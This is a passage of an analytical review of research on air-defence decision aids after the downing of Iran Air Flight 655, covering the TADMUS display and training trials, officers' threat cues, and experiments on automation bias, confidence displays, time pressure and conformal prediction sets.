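- **Track profile.** A side view plotted the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, with its path so far and the reach of both sides' weapons. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising towards the ship.
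- **Track summary.** This gave the current speed, altitude, IFF replies and intelligence. A later version added an arrow for climbing, level or descending flight.
- **Response manager.** A chart set out the planned responses, such as warnings, against the aircraft's distance.
- **Comparison to norms.** Coloured squares showed how closely the aircraft's behaviour matched that of known threats.
- **Basis for assessment.** This listed the evidence for and against a hypothesis, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. Calling a contact a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which a friendly aircraft could fly out and check.

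The software also displayed a list of tracks in order of priority and a list of alerts. Its designers wanted to support officers' decisions without automating them. But it still calculated a threat assessment and ranked the tracks, so it was a classifier too, and an officer in a hurry could have accepted its answer without checking it.

### The simulator trial

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many contacts, some highly ambiguous, appeared in a short time. Observers timed the teams' actions and recorded what they said. At set points, they also asked the teams which contacts mattered most. A separate group of five experts supplied the right answers.

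| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified | More in the early and middle parts of a scenario, no difference late |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | More often |
| Radio warnings and use of targeting radar as a warning | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No significant difference |
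| Questions about speed, altitude, IFF or identity | Fewer |
| Questions about where a track was or how it had responded | No difference |
| Questions about ambiguous orders | Slightly more, not significant |

Some of the missing effects make sense because the prototype was not linked to the map, so it could hardly help anyone find a track there. The extra questions about ambiguous orders may be a good sign. Officers tended to refer to tracks more precisely when they had the prototype, and their teams asked which track they meant when an order was unclear. Such a question might have exposed the reused track number on the Vincennes, if that was what misled the crew.

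The result for warnings is harder to interpret. Several experts thought that captains with a clear picture might reasonably choose not to warn an aircraft they considered harmless, to avoid provoking it. If they are right, a good display could lead to more warnings, fewer warnings or no change.

The published results also leave out how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, which is the outcome that matters most here. Faster defence against real threats could mean that officers distinguished threats better or that they were readier to act against any contact. Only the number of false alarms could separate these explanations. Officers did rate the basis for assessment highly as a way to avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but those ratings are opinions about what the display would do.

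The scoring of defensive actions is also a weak point. It used a modified version of a team-performance index, and later TADMUS researchers acknowledged that raters had struggled to agree when using that index.

Eight teams is also a very small sample. The drop in sensor-data messages had a test value of 2.16, just above the 2.13 needed for significance with 16 independent pairs of measurements. But results from the same team are not independent, and with one pair per team the required value rises to 2.36. A trial this small could not have shown that the display was safe, either. Even if no team had fired at a harmless aircraft in the 16 runs with the prototype, the true rate could still have been as high as 17% of runs, assuming the runs were independent.

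Small studies of experts are better at showing that something can happen. A few cases are enough to disprove the claim that experienced officers never confuse a climb with a descent. Such studies can also show that a design doesn't work as planned. Officers disliked the comparison to norms and did not use it as intended, even though it supported feature matching, the strategy they used most. The designers therefore dropped it. The track profile supported the same strategy and was popular, so the theory alone could not predict which design would work.

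### Which cues carry the most weight

Officers also considered the prototype's method of ranking threats too simple, which led to new studies of how they judge threats themselves. In 2002, Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarised the results. The participants were US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea. They drew on 18 cues altogether, but typically used only six to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order:

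1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF mode
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to an air route
6. its radar emissions

Officers usually weigh three of these cues before anything the ship's radar measures about the aircraft's flight. For Flight 655, the origin and the intelligence revealed little about the aircraft itself, and the military code probably came from another one. An officer who followed the usual order would have had good reason to suspect a fighter before considering the climb.

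The officers seemed to begin with a type of aircraft in mind, such as an airliner or a military jet, and then check whether the cues fitted. They showed no sign of switching to another type when the data conflicted with the first. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they explained the conflict away by finding another cause or guessing at the pilot's intentions. An officer expecting a fighter, for instance, could treat a civil transponder code as a disguise.

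The crews did not ignore conflicting evidence, and a surprise in just one of the six main cues often changed how threatening they thought the aircraft was. The distinction between identity and threat helps explain how Commander Carlson of the USS Sides could accept the F-14 label and still judge the aircraft harmless. A crew can therefore misidentify an aircraft and still make the right decision, provided it doesn't infer intent from the label alone.

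The order in which officers receive evidence also affects their judgments, although under Bayes' rule it should not. Liebhaber and Feher cite experiments that found this effect among Navy air-defence officers (Perrin and colleagues, 2001) and Army Patriot officers (Adelman and colleagues, 1996). These findings count against Klein's view that such biases hardly matter among experienced people, although an effect on judgments in an experiment does not necessarily change a decision to fire.

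The researchers also wrote an algorithm that imitated the officers. Its threat ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, and it differed from them no more than they differed from one another. These results show that the algorithm reproduced how officers judge threats, but not that the officers were right. If officers give too much weight to where an aircraft came from, a system built to imitate them will too, and they may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

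### Training crews to question a report

TADMUS also worked on training, because better displays would not have helped the officer on the Vincennes who called out "possible COMAIR" and got only a raised hand in reply. Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999) that earlier experiments, mostly with teams of three or five, had shown that training improved performance under stress. They then planned a trial that combined training with the display.

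The trial was to compare eight six-person teams using an ordinary simulator with eight that also had the display and about five and a half hours of training. The training began with a computer course on decision making and a short workshop on teamwork. The teams then practised a scenario and reviewed it with an instructor, who could replay it and pause at difficult moments. After a second scenario, the student playing the captain led the review, and team members had to recall specific examples of their own good and poor teamwork. Observers would score how well team members exchanged information, communicated, took the initiative and supported one another, for example by catching a colleague's mistake.

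These reviews give junior members a regular chance to criticise the team's work, including the captain's. That could make it easier for them to speak up in a real engagement, when nobody has asked for their opinion. But the trial was not well suited to testing this, because all the participants were students at the same school, including the one who played the captain. Contradicting a fellow student is much easier than contradicting a commanding officer in battle, where even Carlson, himself a warship captain, did not voice his doubts.

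The design would also have made it hard to tell whether any improvement came from the training or the display. No group was to receive the training without the display, and only five teams, in a pilot study, used the display without the training. When Johnston and colleagues wrote, four teams had finished and they had no results to report.

### From the laboratory to the ship

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer they developed from TADMUS findings while budget cuts and smaller crews were shifting more training onto ships.

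It is less clear whether the display ever entered service. Schmorrow was still studying its usability in September 1998, in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*. Four years later, Liebhaber and Feher were still proposing a ranked list of contacts and a window showing the evidence for and against each one. They also suggested a history of each aircraft's track numbers, which experienced officers had asked for. At the time, air-defence teams kept their lists of the most important contacts by hand, on a status board or on paper.

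## Experiments on automated identification aids

The published results of the Navy's simulator trial do not include how often teams fired at harmless aircraft. Experimenters can count such mistakes in studies with ordinary volunteers, because they decide when an aid will be wrong and can repeat the situation many times, with and without the aid.

Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to act on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. Many researchers describe the behaviour itself as compliance, which means acting when the aid raises an alarm, or reliance, which in its narrow sense means assuming that all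 is well when there is no alarm.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

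Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
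| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid caught 97% of the unannounced events, so the events were not hard to notice. Students with the aid caught only about three in five. They also followed wrong instructions about two times in three, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them did so every time.

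The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating it does not explain what they did. But those who made more errors tended to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges.

The students with the aid had a higher total score than those without it, although the 1999 abstract states that people without the aid "out-performed" those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The aid gained students about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost them about six where it failed. Whether it was worth having depends on how serious the errors are, and in air defence one wrongful launch can easily outweigh many small mistakes. If each mistake caused by the aid's failures had counted as much as two ordinary ones, the aid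 would have done more harm than good.

### Attempts to make people check

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Each pair had a pilot and a co-pilot, who also did arithmetic problems but helped watch the screen. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone, although two people who each missed 31% independently would both miss the same event only about one time in ten. Either the two students tended to miss the same events, or the co-pilot noticed and didn't alert the pilot in time.

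Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect, and telling students that they must verify the instructions did not clearly improve their performance. Students whose training explained automation bias and how to avoid it did better, following 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But the explanation did not reduce omission errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while an unannounced event gives them no cue to look.

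Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computer displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change their behaviour, but those who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. The witnesses from the Vincennes may likewise have sincerely remembered things that did not happen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a finding by Mosier and colleagues that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

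### Friends and enemies at a checkpoint

In the cockpit task, the aid's silence encouraged people to do nothing. With an IFF device, silence can encourage them to shoot.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a study for Canada's defence research agency, tested two aids. Twenty-four volunteers played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked past one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, whom they could recognise by their weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether they were aiming their rifle. One aid was a light on the player's own rifle, which turned blue if the figure in the sights replied as a friend. The other was a handheld map of friendly soldiers' positions.

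With either aid, the volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends than they did unaided, and neither aid was clearly better. The map also made them more willing to shoot when in doubt, but they stayed cautious with the light.

In a second experiment with 24 people, Bryant and Smith delayed the map by ten seconds. The volunteers hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friends, probably because a friend who had moved since the last update was standing where the map showed nobody. Warning the volunteers about the delay did not solve the problem. They knew that an empty spot on the map was now weaker evidence of an enemy, but to use that knowledge they would have had to work out where each friend had walked in the meantime. The same correction is much harder for aircraft, because an airliner at 380 knots covers about a nautical mile in ten seconds.

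The number of friends shot partly reflects the instructions. Volunteers in pilot studies were so afraid of hitting a friend that they held back too much, so the researchers added a story about an imminent attack on an orphanage. Everyone heard the same story, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the totals.

### Why "no reply" becomes "enemy"

Bryant and Smith warn that users can misread a missing reply. A single light makes this easy because its two states, on and off, are easy to match to the soldier's two choices, to shoot or not. The light is also very reliable when it is on, because hardly anyone but a friend can produce the right reply, and a user may wrongly trust it as much when it is off. Users can also easily make the mistake of concluding that everyone who fails to reply is an enemy because every enemy fails to reply.

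In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid's "unknown" response is. Their 24 participants used a simulated aid at different levels of reliability, and half were told the level. Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) reports that people used the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately.

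These results are encouraging, but the reliability of "unknown" depends on the mix of targets as well as the equipment. Suppose that half of all targets are enemies and that a quarter of friends fail to reply. Then 80% of silent targets are enemies. If only one target in ten is an enemy, the figure falls to 31% with the same equipment and the same faults. A display that still showed 80% would be badly misleading. Participants in an experiment don't face this problem because the researchers know and control the mix of targets.

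More general efforts to correct people's trust have had mixed results. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback meant to match people's trust to an aid's real abilities did not make them use it more accurately, but making the aid more transparent did help.

### Distrust after visible errors

People can also use a good aid too little, which researchers call disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students photographs of terrain around an Army base and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions.

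Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored participants' trust in it, even when the aid did not deserve that trust. A crew that hears a plausible explanation of a fault may therefore feel that the fault is under control, even if the crew does not know how often it occurs.

The Patriot crew that had shot down the Navy Hornet showed similar distrust a day later, when they ignored the missile symbols on their screen. Their distrust was probably right. The students' distrust was a mistake because the aid was still good, but the two situations could look much the same from inside the control station.

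### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automated identification aids. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by a few features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some of the features partly or completely hidden.

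After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed team member and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the advice was right

In some rounds there was no advice, and the first answer stood.

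People changed their answer in 23% of the roughly 80,000 rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had supposedly finished its testing. They followed human advisers more than AI ones when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed the AI more when it was described as untested. Because the advice was random, it should have disagreed with the first answer about half the time. People have little reason to change an answer that the adviser supports, so they may have changed their answer in as many as 46% of disagreements.

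Changing an answer after AI advice can be reasonable rather than biased, since someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, even with no time limit. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice in 18% of cases, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

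Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's likelihood of changing an answer after AI advice varies with their knowledge and experience of AI. They measured these with an index that combines a short quiz, familiarity with AI and practical experience. In their model, the likelihood is 20% at the bottom of the index, rises to 25%, and falls to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident in their knowledge.

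The rise is based on much more data than the fall. Three-quarters of the answers came from people in roughly the bottom third of the scale, and only 25 people in the whole survey answered both quiz questions correctly, so the 16% describes a kind of person who was rare in the survey. People who follow AI less are also not necessarily better at judging when to follow it. Better evidence for the theory is that among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased. But the researchers could not assign that knowledge at random, and it may partly reflect general ability or how seriously people took the survey.

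### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

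When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may have helped. The cadets knew more about AI, but in this analysis knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the result does not support the curve in the earlier survey. The cadets had also volunteered, and may have cared more about identifying military aircraft.

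The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they were told that the adviser had finished its testing, whereas this description hardly affected the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration. It would be sensible outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often. The result shows that a description of an aid's testing can influence future officers even when it is unrelated to the aid's accuracy. Crews who are told that faulty equipment is sound could be misled in the same way.

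The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as aversion to algorithms. That figure almost certainly overstates the aversion. Its denominator matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Since about half the advice was right, 45% of all these rounds would mean that people kept their answer in some 90% of the rounds with correct advice. The cadets had been right 77% of the time in practice, so in most of those rounds they probably already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

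### How well the experiments match the shootdowns

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its three case studies. The experiments fit some of these incidents better than others. The crew that shot down the Hornet had speed data on a separate tab but did not open it before the launch, much as Skitka's students followed the aid without looking at the gauges. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check its label against. The West Point study excluded rounds in which people could not verify the advice, so the Tornado incident would hardly count as a test of automation bias by that study's standard.

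The Vincennes case fits these experiments worst. The official investigation does not support the West Point paper's account of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Aegis recorded the right altitude and a civil transponder code, but it never labelled the aircraft an airliner. The crew neglected this accurate data because they believed their colleagues, not because they had seen the machine fail. Horowitz and Kahn's participants showed a mild version of this preference for human judgment when they followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI.

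Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also differs from combat in that participants gave their own answer before hearing the advice, so it measures how often people abandon a view they already hold. A combat crew often sees the system's label before forming any view. The survey's switching rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a crew would accept a label shown from the start, and it could easily be too low.

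Volunteers also don't risk losing a ship or killing anyone, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Fear of a fatal mistake might make a real crew check more carefully, but fear of an incoming missile might make them feel they have no time to check. The experiments also don't include a captain, a voice circuit or rumours passed between consoles. Skitka's pairs came closest, but each pair was two students at one screen.

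The most important difference between these experiments and combat may be how often the aid fails. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and about half the advice in the aircraft survey was wrong. Researchers need frequent failures to measure anything in a short session, but such failures also make people more wary. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A combat system that misidentifies one friendly aircraft in many thousands gives its crew far less reason to doubt it than any of these aids gave the volunteers.

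## Experiments on AI confidence displays and time limits

The AI adviser in the aircraft survey named an identity without showing a confidence level for that particular aircraft. Researchers in medicine, identity checking and image labelling have varied what an aid displays, when its advice appears and how long people have to use it. They have rarely varied all three together, so the evidence on displays of uncertainty and on deadlines comes largely from different experiments.

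### Ten seconds with a tissue sample

The experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the situation of a hurried expert with a fallible classifier. In it, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Doctors need this figure because some genetic tests give false results when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

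The AI helped on average. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown seemed to increase their error less when they had the AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

The AI also introduced mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if an expert first placed the sample on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts' errors in these cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but these averages come from few cases, which varied widely.

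In another 29 assessments, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but when experts followed it across the threshold, they ended up on the wrong side more often than the right one. This matters for any decision that depends on a threshold, including a decision to fire.

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but the study's design might. Each expert had given their "own" estimate two weeks earlier, and people often give different numbers when they judge a difficult image twice, especially in a hurry. Some of the harmful changes, and some of the apparent increase in reliance, may be ordinary inconsistency. The study had no group that judged the images twice without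 the AI, so we don't know how much.

### Whether a deadline makes people follow the machine

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on this question is mixed. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that people under time pressure missed more dangerous items in a simulated baggage check, even with an automated aid. Rieger and Manzey later gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. The shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid when the aid's advice came before the inspection, but only without the aid when the advice came afterwards. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as a case of people relying less on automation when they were short of time.

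Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked members of the public to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The screen showed everything people needed to check the recommendation. In the timed blocks, each puzzle had a suggested limit of 60 seconds. A clock turned red when time ran out, but people could still answer.

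The table shows the results of the first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Second-best answers earned half credit. In each pair of figures, the first is untimed and the second is timed.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Agreement with wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% / 59% | 63 / 41 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 74% / 72% | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
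| Advice shown after a first answer | 75% / 75% | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
| A random mix of these | 70% / 65% | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |

The increase from 51% to 56% could be due to chance. People who had worked against the clock also kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the clock. This time the clock clearly increased agreement with poor advice when people saw the advice from the start. These agreement rates overstate the AI's influence, because some people would have picked the second-best medicine on their own.

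People who agreed with poor advice more often than most in the first half of the second experiment tended to do so in the second half too, and they answered faster. Among people who got a random mix of help, the less compliant half outperformed both people without help and the AI alone, but the more compliant half did not. Among the pathologists, reliance fell by about 0.06 for each level up a four-level experience scale, so the most experienced group would be about 0.18 below the least experienced. Both results suggest that an average rate of overreliance may describe few operators.

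In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants solved spatial problems or estimated quantities, gave a first answer, and then saw an AI's suggestion. They were less likely to accept the suggestion when they had less time to make the final decision. They usually kept their first answer.

These findings conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance on AI, but one explanation would fit most of them. People who are short of time may keep whichever answer they already have. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people started with their own answer and needed time to reconsider it. The pathologists, and the people in the alien task who saw the AI's advice from the start, already had the AI's answer on the screen and needed time to reject it. None of the three experiments tested this explanation directly.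 If it is right, a deadline should increase reliance on a combat system that labels a track before anyone has studied it.

People can use a machine more without checking it less. In a simulated missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people called on the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. *Offloading Score* (2026), however, reports that among people who used AI tools for longer pieces of work, those with less time delegated more of the work and reused the output with fewer changes.

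### Judging first, then seeing the advice

Making people commit to their own answer first can keep them from adopting the machine's too easily. In the alien puzzles, this seemed to reduce agreement with poor advice, but the difference from showing the advice immediately was statistically clear only in the second experiment, and only under time pressure.

In the first experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the advice also took 17 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw it immediately, whether or not there was a clock. That is more than a quarter of the minute the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado. But the delay depends on the task, and an experienced operator may need much less than 17 seconds to form a first view of a contact. In the second experiment, the delay appeared only under time pressure. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in the reading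 of medical X-rays, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the order did not affect how long people took. They also note that experts may pay less attention to good advice once they have worked out their own answer.

A quicker alternative is to show the advice only when it contradicts the person. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked 86 members of the public to judge, with no time limit, whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When people learned that the AI disagreed, they changed their answer in 44% of cases. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when they saw the advice from the start, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

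This arrangement has a weakness that is not visible in the average. When the AI was wrong, people gave the same wrong answer in about 28% of cases if they had seen its advice from the start, and in about 38% if they saw it only after a disagreement. Most of the errors in the second group came from pairs of faces that misled both the person and the AI. Because the two agreed, no warning appeared and the person had no reason to look again. Such shared errors could easily be more common on a warship, where the evidence overlaps more.

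Kokje and colleagues also let a separate group of 80 people request advice. These participants asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and then tended to accept it. This improved their answers when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was no better than when everyone saw the advice immediately.

### Percentages, words and explanations

Showing a percentage beside a label can help stop people trusting a doubtful classification only if the classifier is calibrated. If it is, about 90 out of every 100 contacts to which it gives a 90% probability of being airliners really are airliners. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the raw scores of modern neural networks are not automatically calibrated. Engineers have to check the scores against cases with known answers and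 correct them if necessary.

People can also misunderstand a percentage that the software has calculated correctly. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, the AI's verdict came with a similarity rating for the two faces. The verdict was a match if the rating was above 60%, a cut-off the researchers had explained to all participants. A rating of 55% therefore meant "different people", although it sounds like slightly better than even odds of a match.

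The ratings did not improve overall performance. When people could choose whether to see them, they asked for them on 12% of the pairs the AI got right and 20% of the pairs it got wrong, so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. After asking, they were less likely to follow the AI, which also led them to reject some correct advice. Kokje and colleagues call the ratings detrimental, but that conclusion is too strong because people probably asked for them on harder pairs, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. Still, three earlier face-matching studies that Kokje and colleagues cite also found that similarity ratings did not stop people from following wrong advice.

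None of these experiments tested confidence expressed in words, such as "probably an airliner". Such a phrase is quick to hear, but two people can attach very different probabilities to it, and people can easily leave it out when they repeat a report, as may have happened aboard the Vincennes.

The classifiers in these experiments were specialised models, and several were years old when tested. Their results cannot show how closely the stated confidence of late 2026's general-purpose AI models matches their accuracy. A high accuracy score would not show this either. A model that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer 99% confidence makes five times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies.

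Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations of an AI's advice improved performance or had no effect, and others in which they made people more likely to accept wrong advice, possibly because the presence of an explanation increases trust. The experiments on pathologists and alien medicines both included explanations with the AI's advice. Time pressure still increased reliance in both, so an explanation is evidently not enough to prevent that. Neither experiment had a group that saw the same advice without an explanation, so they cannot show whether the explanations helped or how many seconds people spent reading them.

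### A set of possible labels

Instead of choosing one label, software can list every label that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which labels to include, with a guarantee about how often the list will contain the right one:

probability that the true label is in the set ≥ 1 − α

The designers choose the error rate α. If α is 0.1, the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

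Suppose engineers have 19 past contacts whose identities they know. For each contact, they subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true identity from 1, so a high score means a bad mistake. They rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the eighteenth, because 18 is 90% of 19 + 1. If that score is 0.85, the display will list every identity to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%. A new contact rated 70% airliner, 20% fighter and 10% missile appears as "airliner or fighter", while one rated 97% airliner appears as "airliner". The number of identities listed thus shows how uncertain the classifier is.

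Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets on 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for less than a quarter of a second, judged the emotion in online comments, or decided what kind of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three labels, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

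People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three labels in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained only one label. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the task about names, and nobody had a deadline. People chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its guarantee justified, but relied slightly too much on the fixed lists.

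In two of the three tasks, though, the model's top label alone was more accurate than people using the sets. In the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. So a display can improve human decisions and still leave them worse than the machine's, as in most of the luggage-screening results.

People can also miss the right answer when it is in the set. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the conformal set included the correct label in 79.7% of the cases that the model misclassified. The study presents this as a way of keeping the true diagnosis under consideration, but it did not test whether doctors would choose it. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) suggests that they might not. When participants using a conformal set mislabeled ordinary images, the set contained the correct label 60%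 of the time.

In that experiment, 599 members of the general public each labelled 16 images. They were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one label and its score, 64% with ten labels and their scores, and 66% with a conformal set. Those with longer lists took slightly longer. People were also willing to pay about twice as much for each display as it added to their expected earnings.

For air defence, the guarantee is seriously limited because it is an average over all contacts. If one contact in 50 is hostile, a 95% guarantee could hold even if the set left out "hostile" for every hostile aircraft. Engineers can calibrate each category separately, but to guarantee 99% coverage of hostile aircraft without putting "hostile" in every set, they would need at least 99 recorded encounters with real attackers.

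A prediction set also leaves out the probabilities. A captain who would fire if the chance of a fighter were at least 20% cannot tell from "airliner or fighter" whether that chance is 16% or 60%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes more generally that nobody has fully defined the best way for a person to use such a set. Adding the probabilities would help if the classifier is calibrated, but would also give the captain more to read.

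### Inputs unlike the training data

The conformal guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the ones used for calibration, which roughly means that all the cases could have come from the same source in any order. *ConRad* (2026), which applies the method to measurements from medical images, warns that even a change of scanner may require recalibration. A war is a much bigger change, because aircraft fly different routes and jamming alters the signals.

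The pathology experiment included a realistic version of this problem. Its researchers trained the AI on one set of breast-cancer images and then used it on images from three sources, including a set of bowel-cancer images. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts gave less weight to its poor estimates than to its good ones, but the poor estimates still influenced them.

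The image-labelling experiment tested unfamiliar inputs more systematically by altering some pictures so that they no longer resembled the training data. For altered images that the classifier could still handle, a single label with a score worked best, giving 89.6% accuracy compared with 79.5% for conformal sets. The ranking changed for images that were hard for the classifier, which the table divides by the size of the conformal set.

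| Display | Accuracy when sets averaged 30 labels | Accuracy when sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| One label with its score | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten labels with their scores | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

In both groups, people did worse with a single label and its confidence score than with no help. The scores were poorly calibrated on these images, so people could not reliably use them to spot a wrong label. In the second group, people shown ten labels did worst, probably because the list contained the right answer only about 20% of the time.

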